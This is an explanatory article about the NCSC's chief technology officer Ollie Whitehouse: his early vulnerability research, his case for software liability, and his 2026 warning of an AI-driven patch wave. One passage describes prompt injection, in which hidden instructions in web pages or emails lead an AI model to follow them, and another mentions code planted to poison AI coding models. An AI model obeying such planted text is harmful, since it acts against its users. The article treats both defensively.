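# Ollie Whitehouse on AI, software vulnerabilities and secure design at the UK National Cyber Security Centre

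## From vulnerability researcher to chief technology officer of the NCSC

Ollie Whitehouse is the chief technology officer of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence. He took the post in late 2023 after more than two decades in private companies, where he spent much of his time finding security flaws in other firms' products. He has since made three connected arguments in public. He told the government's CYBERUK conference in May 2024 that the technology market does not reward companies for building secure products. In his 2026 "patch wave" warning, he argued that AI will expose decades of flawed software faster than anyone can repair it. He has also argued that AI systems themselves need safeguards from the outset.

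Many security researchers hold similar views, but Whitehouse's have more influence because of his position. The NCSC responds to cyber attacks on British organisations, writes the guidance that companies and public bodies follow, and works with the intelligence agencies to understand who is attacking and how. Its warnings therefore draw on information that outsiders lack and cannot check, so their weight depends partly on trust.

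### Career

In 2003 Whitehouse was director of security architecture at @stake, a security consultancy. Bluetooth was spreading through phones and laptops, and many makers relied on little more than a "non-discoverable" mode, in which a device ignores requests broadcast to all devices in range. In *War Nibbling*, Whitehouse (2003) reasoned from the specification that such a device should still answer a request sent to its own address, because devices already paired with it need a way to update names and services. Tests confirmed this. He then wrote RedFang, a program that tries one address after another until a device replies. A press report on the Information Security News mailing list called it the first hacking tool aimed at Bluetooth.

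The manufacturer TDK objected that the search would take 11 hours. Whitehouse answered that eight USB adapters working in parallel would cut it to about 90 minutes for one vendor's range of addresses, and he soon announced a faster version that could in theory use up to 127 adapters. When the @stake team found flaws in another firm's Bluetooth equipment, he told a reporter that "they're common programming issues as opposed to Bluetooth issues." His complaint that the industry repeats old mistakes in new products was an early form of the argument he now makes in government.

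By 2007 Whitehouse was at the antivirus company Symantec, studying address space layout randomisation, a defence that Microsoft had just built into Windows Vista. Many attacks work by corrupting a program's memory, and to exploit this an attacker usually has to know where the program's code and data are stored. Randomising those locations makes a given attack less likely to succeed, though it doesn't remove the underlying flaw.

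Whitehouse (2007), in *An Analysis of Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows Vista*, tested how randomly Vista placed programs in memory. He wrote a small program that recorded where Windows had put the program's main parts, and ran it 11,500 times over twelve days. He restarted the machine between runs because Vista chose some addresses only once per startup. One block of memory, which holds Windows's own details about a running program, was supposed to land in any of 16 places with equal probability. It landed in one of them 25% of the time, so an attacker who guessed that place would be right one time in four instead of one in sixteen. Memory requested through one of Microsoft's own functions landed at only 95 different addresses, compared with 192 for the standard C equivalent.

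The program's stack, another area of memory, had 16,384 possible starting points, too many to judge from such a small sample. Microsoft acknowledged two of the problems and attributed them to a weakness in its implementation. But in public, a Microsoft product manager quoted in Computerwoche's *Symantec offers mixed grades for Vista security* said that no Vista feature was meant as a "silver bullet" and that Symantec had not properly addressed the options available to users.

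Whitehouse then ran research for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at BlackBerry, according to UKAuthority, and joined NCC Group, a British security company, in 2012. NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 31 May 2022* (2022) lists him as chief technical officer, in charge of technical strategy, research, product and development. The job was partly commercial, because he had to make sure that the company had the technology "to exploit market opportunities now and in the future". He therefore criticises the security market as someone who has worked on the seller's side.

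Whitehouse also lobbied to reform the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and Computer Weekly's *NCSC names ex-NCC man as new CTO* describes him as a key player in that campaign. He told The Stack in 2020 that the Act "criminalises any access to a computer system without permission of the system owner". Researchers who study attackers often cannot get that permission. He gave evidence to Parliament's national security strategy committee in 2017 and 2022, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Ollie Whitehouse*.

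He left NCC Group in late 2022 and held several directorships and advisory posts before the NCSC announced his appointment as chief technology officer on 1 September 2023. He was due to start in late October, and AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Whitehouse* confirms that he took up the role in late 2023. The Record's *UK cyber agency announces Ollie Whitehouse as its first ever CTO* reported that the new post took over some of the management board duties of Ian Levy, the former technical director. The same article dates his seat on the NCSC's research advisory panel to 2013, three years before the NCSC existed, so he presumably served a predecessor body at first.

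### From flaw to patch

An invented example makes the later arguments about speed easier to follow. A company's staff log in from home through a machine called a gateway. Its programmer set aside room for a user name of 64 characters but forgot to check the length, so anyone who types a longer name overwrites whatever sits next to it in memory. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner does not allow. Because the gateway has to accept connections from the internet, it is also part of the company's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can try to get in.

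Somebody first has to notice the mistake. It may stay in the code for ten years because the code is long, skilled people are scarce, and nobody pays them to reread the parts that seem to work.

An overlong name will probably only crash the gateway. To take control, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw. The randomisation that Whitehouse measured in Vista makes an exploit harder to develop. Thompson (2020) wrote in *Six Facts about Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows* that defeating it is a precondition for nearly all modern attacks of this type. This can take a specialist days or weeks. If attackers finish the exploit before the maker has issued a fix, they have a zero-day, and the customer can do little except disconnect the gateway or watch it closely.

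If an honest researcher finds the flaw instead and reports it, the maker has to reproduce the problem, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, write a correction and test it on every version it still supports. Then it releases a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, though owners of older models may not get one.

The last delay is at the customer, where someone has to learn that the patch exists, work out that the company owns the affected model, test the update and find an hour when staff can do without remote access. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old software with the new to see what changed and learn where to look for the flaw. For a slow customer, the most dangerous weeks may therefore come after the patch is released. Each owner faces this risk separately. In January 2026 Whitehouse's newsletter, *CTO at NCSC Summary*, covered a flaw in n8n, a tool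 for automating office tasks, that affected an estimated 100,000 servers.

AI may not speed up all of this work equally. A tool that finds flaws and writes exploits helps attackers immediately. It helps defenders only to the extent that makers can turn the findings into tested patches and customers can install them, and installation depends more on staff, budgets and tolerable downtime than on skill with code. If AI also writes and tests good patches, defenders regain some of the lost time, but installing the patches still means the hour without remote access.

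### What the post can decide

The government formed the NCSC in 2016 from several existing bodies, including GCHQ's information assurance arm and the national computer emergency response team. Its formal title is National Technical Authority for cyber security, where "authority" means expertise. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the NCSC as the incident response team under the rules that protect essential services from cyber attack. In that role, it monitors incidents, issues warnings, gives technical support and co-operates with the regulators when they enforce the rules. It has no regulatory function under data protection law. In telecoms, too, the NCSC gives technical advice, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the security rules.

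Whitehouse is responsible for ensuring that the national authority "maintains the capabilities it needs now and in the future", according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Ollie Whitehouse FREng*. He can shape what the NCSC researches, which technical risks it takes seriously and what it tells companies to do about them. In October 2026, for example, two colleagues who sign as Paul J and Brad A announced an AI chapter in the NCSC's research problem book, its published collection of questions for researchers. They wrote that frontier AI, the most capable general models available at a given time, is changing what both attackers and defenders can do.

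As chief technology officer, Whitehouse cannot fine a software maker, take a product off the market or make anyone install a patch. He also cannot change who pays when insecure software causes damage, which is a matter for ministers and Parliament. Several of the remedies he favours require powers like these, so in his speeches on them he is trying to persuade the people who hold those powers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), another government body that often appears in the same debates, tests leading AI models before and after release. Among other things, it examines how much they can help with cyber attacks and how well their safeguards prevent misuse. It has more than 100 technical staff and depends on AI companies for early access to their models. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but in July 2026 the government said it would scrap the department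 and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, as reported in MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Roughly, AISI studies what the models can do, while the NCSC studies what attackers do and how to stop them. Whitehouse may use AISI's test results as evidence, but they are not his findings or the NCSC's.

### The King's College London talk

Less than five months into the job, Whitehouse set out an agenda in a talk at King's College London. According to the university's account, *To tackle the evolving threat landscape, stronger strategies and interventions are crucial* (2024), he said that many other groups now had tools that only states once had, but that "understanding the threat is no longer our primary challenge". He said the difficulty was turning that understanding into effective action.

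He wanted policy on cyber resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them, to rest on evidence. To show what was missing, he asked what resilience should look like in twenty years, whether anyone had defined the measures of success, and whether the country could afford what it hoped for. These questions are awkward for the field because it is much easier to count attacks than to show that a given defence prevented any.

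Whitehouse's suggested remedies were a balance of incentives and disincentives, including tax credits and liability, along with more academic research and more transparency. He welcomed a recent White House paper on measuring software security as a step against "information asymmetry", in which one side of a sale knows much more than the other. A buyer who cannot tell a well-built product from a badly built one has no reason to pay extra for the good one. He said the NCSC's aims included building the evidence, correcting flaws in the market and stepping in for people who could not or would not protect themselves.

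The university's account contains no figures, such as a rate for the tax credit, and no rule for who would be liable or for what. It also does not mention AI. Whitehouse made his case against the market before he linked it to AI, and it could be right even if his forecasts about AI turned out wrong.

### The newsletter as evidence

Whitehouse also publishes a weekly newsletter, CTO at NCSC, signed "Ollie". It gathers links from his reading, most with a quoted extract, and then covers technical reports on particular attackers. It has regular sections on AI and "Market Incentives", the latter mostly about insurance. All four "Market Incentives" entries for the week ending 11 January 2026 were about insurers. For the week ending 5 July, the section had one item on American cyber insurance and another on a lawsuit in which a start-up alleges that a security firm published AI-invented findings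 linking the start-up to Chinese espionage.

Each issue of the newsletter carries a warning that "all attribution is by others and not the UK Government" unless stated otherwise. Attribution means naming who was behind an attack, which is a sensitive matter for an official of an intelligence agency. The newsletter is good evidence of what Whitehouse was paying attention to in a given week, but much weaker evidence of what he believes, since a link is not an endorsement. It is not a guide to NCSC policy, which the centre publishes under its own name.

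His own views appear in short remarks after some of the links and in a closing "reflections" line. The remarks on AI are often sceptical. In January he noted that other writers were still citing claims by the AI company Anthropic "which lacked technical detail" as evidence. In July he linked to an Anthropic engineer's guide to testing models' hacking skills and noted that small tests do not represent real networks and "need to come with various extrapolation caveats". In his January reflection, he wrote "Let this be a warning to us all" about a collection of code planted online to make AI models write insecure programs in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors like the one in the gateway.

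## The argument that the technology market does not reward security, 2024 to 2025

At CYBERUK in Birmingham in May 2024, Whitehouse gave his first major speech as chief technology officer. He argued that technology companies know how to build products that withstand attack but have little reason to do so, because their customers buy on value and cost. Customers then live with the flaws, he said, and buy more products to compensate for them.

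His first step was the claim that "we know how to design and build resilient, secure technology." The line appears in the NCSC's *National Cyber Security Centre CTO*, a press release issued before he spoke. Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to fix its broken IT security market* illustrated the claim with CHERI, a research design for computer processors. In an ordinary program, a reference to a piece of memory is only an address. With CHERI, the reference also carries the limits of the memory the program may use, and the processor checks those limits at every access. In the earlier gateway example, the 65th character of a user name would make the processor stop the program. Rust gets a similar result in software, by rejecting many such mistakes before the program runs and checking lengths while it does. Either way, this protection, called memory safety, would prevent an attacker from taking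 over the gateway with a long name, though the name might still knock it offline.

The claim is truer of new products than of old ones. The NCSC's January 2025 technical paper *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* recommends both Rust and CHERI but rates changing programming language as hard. Google's Chrome browser contains millions of lines of C++, an older language without full memory safety.

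ITPro's *NCSC CTO says what everyone is thinking about software security* (2024) quoted Whitehouse as saying that disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 14% from 2022 to 2023, to 29,000. He added that security products still contained types of flaw that the field had known about for 24 years, or for more than 70 on another way of counting. These old flaws are better evidence for his argument than the rising count is. According to research cited in the NCSC's paper, the source code in a typical system doubles every three and a half years, or grows by about 22% a year. If that is right, disclosed flaws grew more slowly than code did, and the rising count doesn't show that programmers are getting worse.

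Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO* (2024) reported Whitehouse as saying that, for buyers, "value and cost are still the primary drivers in the market", which he called the enemy of cybersecurity. Company directors were tired of the subject and preferred three-year programmes to long-term investment. Some investors had bought technology companies and kept selling 15-year-old products without updating them. The NCSC was still making the point in November 2026, when it warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed.

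As a result, organisations take a "thousand Band-Aid" approach, adding one security product after another to cover weaknesses. The underlying problem is technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when companies choose short-term gains over resilient products. As with a loan, the benefit is immediate and the burden comes later, in this case partly through the rush of patches that the NCSC forecast in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026).

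Whitehouse wanted companies to measure this debt and record it on their balance sheets, and to be fined for negligence when they sell insecure software. Computer Weekly judged such a change was probably at least a decade away. Accountants would need an agreed way to price undiscovered flaws, and Whitehouse admitted in the same speech that evidence on how to make a whole country resilient was missing.

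### The 2025 restatement

At CYBERUK 2025 Whitehouse called the market "non-functional", according to *NCSC*, a summary by PQShield, which sells encryption technology. In June he and Paul W, the NCSC's principal technical director, followed the speech with a blog post titled *Sausages and incentives*. It gave three reasons why security is neglected: organisations put immediate concerns first, the people who could pay for security often don't bear the losses from going without it, and buyers in long supply chains know too little about what they are buying. The post proposed legislation and liability, agreement across the industry, more transparency about what products contain, and financial rewards for doing the basic work.

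The post was blunter than the speech about who pays. According to the extract in The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* (2025), the cost of underinvestment is borne "not by the vendors, but downstream by customers, insurers ...". This view was already common inside the centre. In the NCSC slides *Incentivising future security*, Waller (2024) had listed "costs borne by consumers and society at large" among the main problems. Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, had also called for a market that encourages secure design in a speech launching its 2024 annual review.

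### Why a sensible company leaves the flaw in

In an invented example, the maker of the gateway has 1,000 customers, and rewriting the login code would cost £300,000. Without the rewrite, ten customers suffer break-ins during the year and lose £50,000 each, or £500,000 in total. The rewrite would therefore leave the maker and its customers £200,000 better off between them. But under the licence, the maker owes nothing for losses from attacks. It would spend £300,000 and save nothing, so it leaves the code alone.

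It could instead do the rewrite and raise the price by £300. Each customer would save £500 on average and ought to accept the higher price. But a rival that has not done the rewrite can make the same promises in its brochure and charge £300 less, and the customer cannot tell the two products apart. Whitehouse had raised this information asymmetry at King's College London. In Birmingham he complained of "claims not meeting reality".

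If each break-in also costs £20,000 to people who had no part in the sale, such as patients whose appointments a hospital has to cancel, even a perfectly informed customer may not count that extra £200,000. Economists call such a cost a negative externality. The Record's *Software companies must be held liable for British economic security, say MPs* quotes Whitehouse's definition, a cost "caused by one party, but financially incurred or received by another". He also counts the customers' own losses as negative externalities.

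A trustworthy certificate would help the customers, who could then pay extra for the better gateway, but would do little for the patients. Liability could cover both groups. A maker that had to pay the full £700,000 in damages would do the rewrite, but one that expected to pay only £250,000 would not. If the rewrite cost £800,000, the maker would rather pay the damages, and gateways would become more expensive. The case for liability is therefore strongest where the flaws are cheap to avoid.

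There is some evidence that real markets behave like this. Horne told a House of Commons committee that many suppliers treat security features such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, as "premium add-ons". Companies do charge for security that buyers can see, but charging for the absence of a flaw is much harder. Joe Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, told The Record that makers of internet-connected devices stopped using easily guessed default passwords only after Parliament banned them.

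### Forgivable and unforgivable flaws

The NCSC's January 2025 paper offers a way to identify "unforgivable" flaws, meaning those that were easy to avoid. It names no author, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Eradicate “Unforgivable” Vulnerabilities* credits the accompanying blog post to "Ollie N", who is not Whitehouse. The term "unforgivable" comes from *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* by Christey (2007), who had in mind products so weak that even unskilled attackers could break in within minutes.

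The NCSC started from a published list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness and picked 11 countermeasures. It gave each countermeasure one to three points for cost, for how widely developers know it, and for technical feasibility, with three the worst score. A countermeasure with a total of 3 or 4 is easy, 5 or 6 is medium, and 7 to 9 is hard. An analyst then identifies which countermeasures would have prevented a particular vulnerability, and the vulnerability counts as unforgivable if any of them is easy.

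The paper works through a case of SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed, so that an attacker can type a command of their own. The maker's patch had made three changes:

| Change in the patch | Countermeasure | Score | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a safer database library | Libraries or frameworks | 6 | Medium |
| Removed a function that read user input | Reducing the attack surface | 5 | Medium |
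| Cleared variables before using them | Input validation | 3 | Easy |

One easy fix was enough for the NCSC to conclude that the flaw should never have existed. The gateway's flaw would be judged the same way, because checking the length of a user name is also input validation and scores one point on each of the three measures.

However, the NCSC's own SQL example was difficult to find, so "unforgivable" now means easy to prevent, where Christey had meant easy to find. The method also classes some of the most damaging flaws as forgivable. One type, "use after free", occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already given back. The only countermeasure the paper lists is a safer programming language, which scores 8, so these flaws count as forgivable. Yet the type accounts for 44 entries in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, the second-highest number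 among the 25. A regulator who fined companies only for unforgivable flaws would miss them, and companies would have less reason to adopt the memory-safe languages that the same paper recommends. The scores also assume that developers build the countermeasure in from the start. Adding it to an old product costs far more, and most of the technical debt is in old products.

### The software code and its critics

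The government's main remedy was the *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) designed with the NCSC and outside experts and launched at CYBERUK 2025. It contains 14 principles for companies that sell software to organisations, and a senior leader at each company has to take responsibility for them. Among other things, the company should know which outside components its software contains, test updates before release, publish a way for researchers to report vulnerabilities, supply patches promptly, and give customers at least a year's notice before support ends. The code of practice is not aimed mainly at volunteers who maintain open-source software, and companies that build that software into their products have to manage the risk themselves.

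The code says that companies "shall" do these things, but it is voluntary. A company can show customers a completed self-assessment form, which partly solves the information problem, although the company is assessing its own work. DSIT is developing a certification scheme that could make the answers more credible. By contrast, makers of consumer smart devices have had legal duties since April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which covers default passwords, how long support lasts and how to report vulnerabilities.

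RUSI's *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy* (2025), by Jarnecki and Jamie MacColl, argued that Britain had been an early leader on secure design in 2018 but had since lost momentum, and that most of its recent work seemed "busy" without being effective. It called the codes for software and AI rigorous and practical but saw little evidence that companies would adopt them on the scale required. Jarnecki described the measures in Whitehouse's June post as "lots of carrots". The two researchers praised Whitehouse as outspoken, and their complaint was about ministers, who might not want to impose costs on business while promising economic growth.

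Officials can answer that the code was only weeks old when RUSI judged it. DSIT says it is monitoring uptake through a survey, and professional bodies have joined an ambassador scheme, as ISACA's *What is the UK's Software Security Code of Practice?* describes. Only adoption figures would settle the argument. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, published in early 2026, again found that the voluntary approach had fallen short. It recommended a consultation on software liability in 2026 and limited liability for suppliers in government contracts from 2027, according to Whittaker's *RUSI paper calls for a more interventionist UK cyber strategy*. Whitehouse was due to discuss the paper on a panel in February 2026.

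The software industry's more serious objection is that liability would damage the economy by stifling innovation. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against liability on those grounds. The alliance has an interest in the outcome, but liability does have an economic cost. In the gateway example, liability makes sense only because the rewrite costs less than the break-ins, and a badly drafted law would also impose it where the rewrite costs more. American proposals stalled for years over this problem of what standard of care a software maker should have to meet. Liability would also do nothing about attackers who log in with stolen passwords, which RUSI lists among the main ways in for ransomware gangs.

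In November 2025 the Commons Business and Trade Committee moved towards Whitehouse's position, calling for liability for software developers and asking ministers to make the code legally binding. In October 2026 the government promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, describes this as the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government and says that it followed years of pressure from Whitehouse in particular. The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page budget document, and the government has not said which department will run the consultation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, put no duties on software developers.

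The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's main duties apply from December 2027, and many British suppliers will have to meet them whatever the UK government decides.

### From ordinary software to AI products

The 2024 and 2025 speeches were about technology in general. Over the same period, the NCSC and the government applied the same idea of secure design to AI in institutional documents, none of which names Whitehouse as its author.

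In November 2023, weeks after Whitehouse arrived, the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI system development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines have no legal force and cover design, development, deployment and operation. Under them, developers should consider how someone might attack a system before building it, check where their models and data come from, protect the finished model from theft and tampering, test it before release and watch how it behaves afterwards. Providers should also take responsibility for security so that users further along the supply chain do not have to.

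A junior minister announced an AI code of practice alongside the software code at CYBERUK 2024, as NCC Group (2024) reported, and DSIT published the AI code in January 2025. Its 13 principles add some duties that ordinary software doesn't need, such as documenting the data and prompts behind a model and safely disposing of the data and model when they are no longer used. The European standards body ETSI then turned the code into a technical specification and later a full standard. At CYBERUK 2026, Horne presented a newly published international standard for AI security, presumably ETSI's, as a global benchmark, according to techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse*.

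Both the code and the standard are voluntary, although a customer can write either into a contract. A company that sells AI software to businesses may fall under both government codes, which overlap on deployment, maintenance and vulnerability management. RUSI's *Perspectives on the Next UK National Cyber Strategy* called the result a patchwork and asked for a single framework. Binding rules could come from consumer protection law. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed that this law should treat software and AI systems as products, which would settle whether a law written for physical goods applies to them.

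Extending Whitehouse's market argument to AI products is an inference. Two parts of the argument fit well, since a buyer can judge the security of an AI model even less easily than that of a gateway, and the losses can fall on people who had no part in the sale. His first step, that the industry already knows how to build the secure version of a product, fits AI less well.

Prompt injection is the clearest case. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI model that reads the text may follow them. In December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned against treating this as a new kind of SQL injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the database its commands and the user's text separately, but a language model processes everything as one stream of text, so a complete fix may never exist. He advised limiting the damage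 by assuming that the model can be fooled, using ordinary software to restrict what it can do, and keeping it away from powerful tools when it reads text from strangers. These precautions matter most for AI agents, which can send messages or change files with little supervision.

Under the NCSC's scoring, a prompt injection flaw would probably count as forgivable, because no easy countermeasure removes the cause. Liability could still make a company more cautious about giving an agent access to a customer's bank account, but it could not make the company fix the flaw, because no fix exists yet.

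## AI finds flaws faster than they can be fixed: the warnings of 2026

Whitehouse's best-known warning about AI concerns old flaws in ordinary software rather than prompt injection, a new kind of flaw in a new kind of product. He gave an early version of the warning on 9 October 2025, on a panel at the National Theatre in London. About 150 founders, investors, security chiefs and government leaders attended, according to *Open letter* (2025) by Harmonic Security, which hosted the event.

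According to the PA news agency, Whitehouse said the under-appreciated threat was that AI would reveal how vulnerable systems already were when nobody had the capacity to work out which findings were real and which mattered most. He expected a "painful correction" for those who could not use AI to defend themselves, but thought the situation would be better in the end.

Reaching the better position depends on how many flaws people fix. Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden flaws and its programmers add 100 a year. If AI helps them find and fix 300 a year, the flaws are gone in five years. If they find 300 a year but have time to fix only 50, the total keeps growing, and each year they add 250 unfixed flaws to a list that would be useful to an attacker.

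### Mythos and Firefox

An example of what the warning described came six months later, in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first kept the model from the public while software makers used it to find and fix flaws in their own products. A British minister, quoted by Professional Security, said that in testing the model had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across major operating systems", including critical flaws that experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades.

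Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model. Lionel Litty, security chief at Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, gave that comparison in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. The figures would show that Mythos is twelve times better at finding flaws only if both models had searched the same code for equally long. They do show that a well-funded project whose code anyone can inspect still had hundreds of undiscovered flaws.

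Mythos may also be less exceptional than it first appeared. According to the notes to *You can't patch the bugpocalypse*, a May podcast by Wilson and Gray, the researchers James Kettle and Niels Provos had shown that "any model" could find zero-days as Mythos does. If so, keeping one model from the public gives defenders little extra time.

### The patch wave post

Whitehouse published his post on the NCSC website on 1 May 2026, according to SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (2026). He began by arguing that every organisation has technical debt, whether it makes technology or only uses it. He wrote that AI, when used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", was now showing the ability to "exploit this technical debt at scale and at pace". He therefore expected a "forced correction" across all types of software, including open-source code and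 programs that customers use over the internet. For customers, this would mean a patch wave, a rush of updates to everything they run.

In his earlier speeches, Whitehouse wanted law and liability to make companies clear this debt. Here the pressure comes from AI and falls on different people. When AI makes flaws easier to find, a flaw in the gateway can cause greater losses, and under the same licence the gateway's customers still bear them.

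Whitehouse advised organisations to start by identifying their external attack surface, the systems they expose to the internet. They should update devices at the edge of the network first, then cloud services, then machines on their own premises. If they cannot update everything, they should prioritise external systems, followed by critical security systems. Some old products no longer receive patches. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, he wrote that owners will have to replace these products or bring them back within support.

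He also told organisations to prepare to patch faster, more often and in greater volume. They should switch on automatic updates, including on embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. They should also use hot patching, which changes a program while it is running, where suppliers offer it. With hot patching, the gateway could be updated without cutting off remote access for an hour. Organisations that can do neither have to plan for frequent updates and decide how much disruption they will accept.

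Beyond patching, Whitehouse asked technology makers to use memory safety and containment, which limits how far an attacker can get after breaking in. He pointed users to Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security measures, and operators of essential services to the NCSC's more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. He also advised larger organisations to seek assurance that their suppliers are ready, including the open-source projects they depend on. Volunteers who maintain free software have no obligation to give that assurance, whereas a commercial supplier can commit to it in a contract.

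### Deciding what to patch first

For organisations that cannot install everything at once, Whitehouse recommended a method such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed. The version for organisations that install patches asks four questions and gives one of four answers: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. "Scheduled" means the next routine maintenance, and "out-of-cycle" means sooner than that. Here is how an invented hospital might use it for two different flaws:

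| Question | Remote access gateway | Internal room-booking server |
|---|---|---|
| Are attackers using the flaw? | Yes | No, and nobody has published an exploit |
| How exposed is the system? | Open to the internet | Reachable from a few internal machines |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | Yes | No |
| How much harm could it do? | Very high: the hospital could not function | Low |
| Decision | Immediate | Defer |

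The scheme allows three answers on exploitation, three on exposure, two on automation and four on harm, which makes 72 combinations. It assigns a decision to each in advance, so the hospital's staff don't have to argue over every patch.

The answer to the first question is the most likely to change. "No" means only that nobody has seen an attack, and a model that can work out an exploit from a newly released patch could make that answer out of date within hours. Before it can answer any of the questions, the hospital also has to know that it owns the room-booking server and what can reach it.

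### The limits of patching faster

Reuters reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA was considering cutting the time federal agencies have to apply patches from an average of three weeks to three days. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, told Infosecurity Magazine that most businesses could not keep up, because many still scan their systems for vulnerabilities only once a month or once a quarter. With monthly scans, a flaw goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, five times the proposed deadline.

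Even an organisation that met the deadline would have a gap in its protection. Suppose attackers start using the gateway's flaw ten days before the maker releases a patch. A customer who takes three weeks to install the patch is exposed for 31 days, and one who takes three days is exposed for 13. Installing it faster can't remove the first ten days. During that time, the only things that help are keeping attackers from reaching the gateway and making sure that breaking into it gets them nowhere useful.

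Whitehouse made much the same point on the *Risky Business Features* podcast on 18 May. The presenters call the expected flood of AI-found flaws the "bugpocalypse". According to the programme notes, *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (Wilson and Gray, 2026), he said that patching faster would not be enough as zero-days were discovered more quickly, and that organisations would also need to reduce their internet-facing attack surface and make better architecture decisions.

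His introduction to a plenary session at CYBERUK 2026 also covered much more than patching. Conference Intel's *Technology and Leadership Plenary* (2026), an AI-written summary and so a rough guide at best, lists several of his priorities: memory-safe languages, hot patching, locked-down computers for the people who administer critical infrastructure, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and ways to establish the identity of AI agents.

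By December the NCSC's advice had become more urgent. After AISI published new test results on AI hacking, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told all organisations that their risks had changed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summed up the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

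### What happened when the government tried it

Organisations can also use AI to find their own flaws before attackers do. Whitehouse's NCSC colleague Ruth C wrote ten questions about doing this. In mid-2026 the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department, tried it on the government's own code with specialists from AISI. The centre's case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, is an institutional document and does not name Whitehouse.

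Teams from nine government organisations met each week for a month and used frontier models to search published government code for flaws. Because the code was already public, they could send it to AI companies with little extra review. The organisers gave the teams access to the models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work, and a person then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners, then had a model investigate the results and look for small weaknesses that an attacker could combine. A third wrote five sets of reusable instructions so that different staff could repeat the same audit across hundreds of services.

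They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. Some were flaws the departments already knew about and had protected against in other ways. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that attackers had used any of the 407.

One critical flaw was in a project supporting a major digital service. The project used GitHub Actions, which runs a project's scripts automatically when certain things happen. An outsider could start a script by posting a specially worded comment on a proposed code change. GitHub normally restricts proposals from unknown contributors, but those restrictions did not apply to a script started by a comment. The script then copied text from the comment into a step that ran as code, the same underlying mistake that allows SQL injection. An attacker could have used this to steal the project's access keys, and perhaps to approve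 changes to the service's software.

The trial supports Whitehouse's concern about triage more strongly than the £32 figure suggests. The organisers found that AI agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and that poorly planned searches added to the work of security teams that were already stretched. They also found that how a team organised the work mattered more than which leading model it used. However, the case study omits the hours staff spent checking findings and the number of false alarms, which are needed to judge whether a small organisation could do the same.

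A second phase will include more departments and extend the search to code the government has not published. That will be a harder test, since published code has already been checked extensively.

### The wave in numbers

Seven months after Whitehouse's post, updates have arrived in the numbers he said organisations should prepare for. Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws in July 2026. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). In November, Richard Horne said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

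By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities across all products worldwide had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

At that rate, attackers use about 1,400 of the 100,000, or one in 71. The total works out at more than 310 new vulnerabilities a day. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 78 hours a day, or about ten people working full days without weekends. An organisation can avoid most of this work by knowing what it owns. If it uses only 2% of the affected products, it would have about six vulnerabilities a day to check, which one person could do in an hour and a half.

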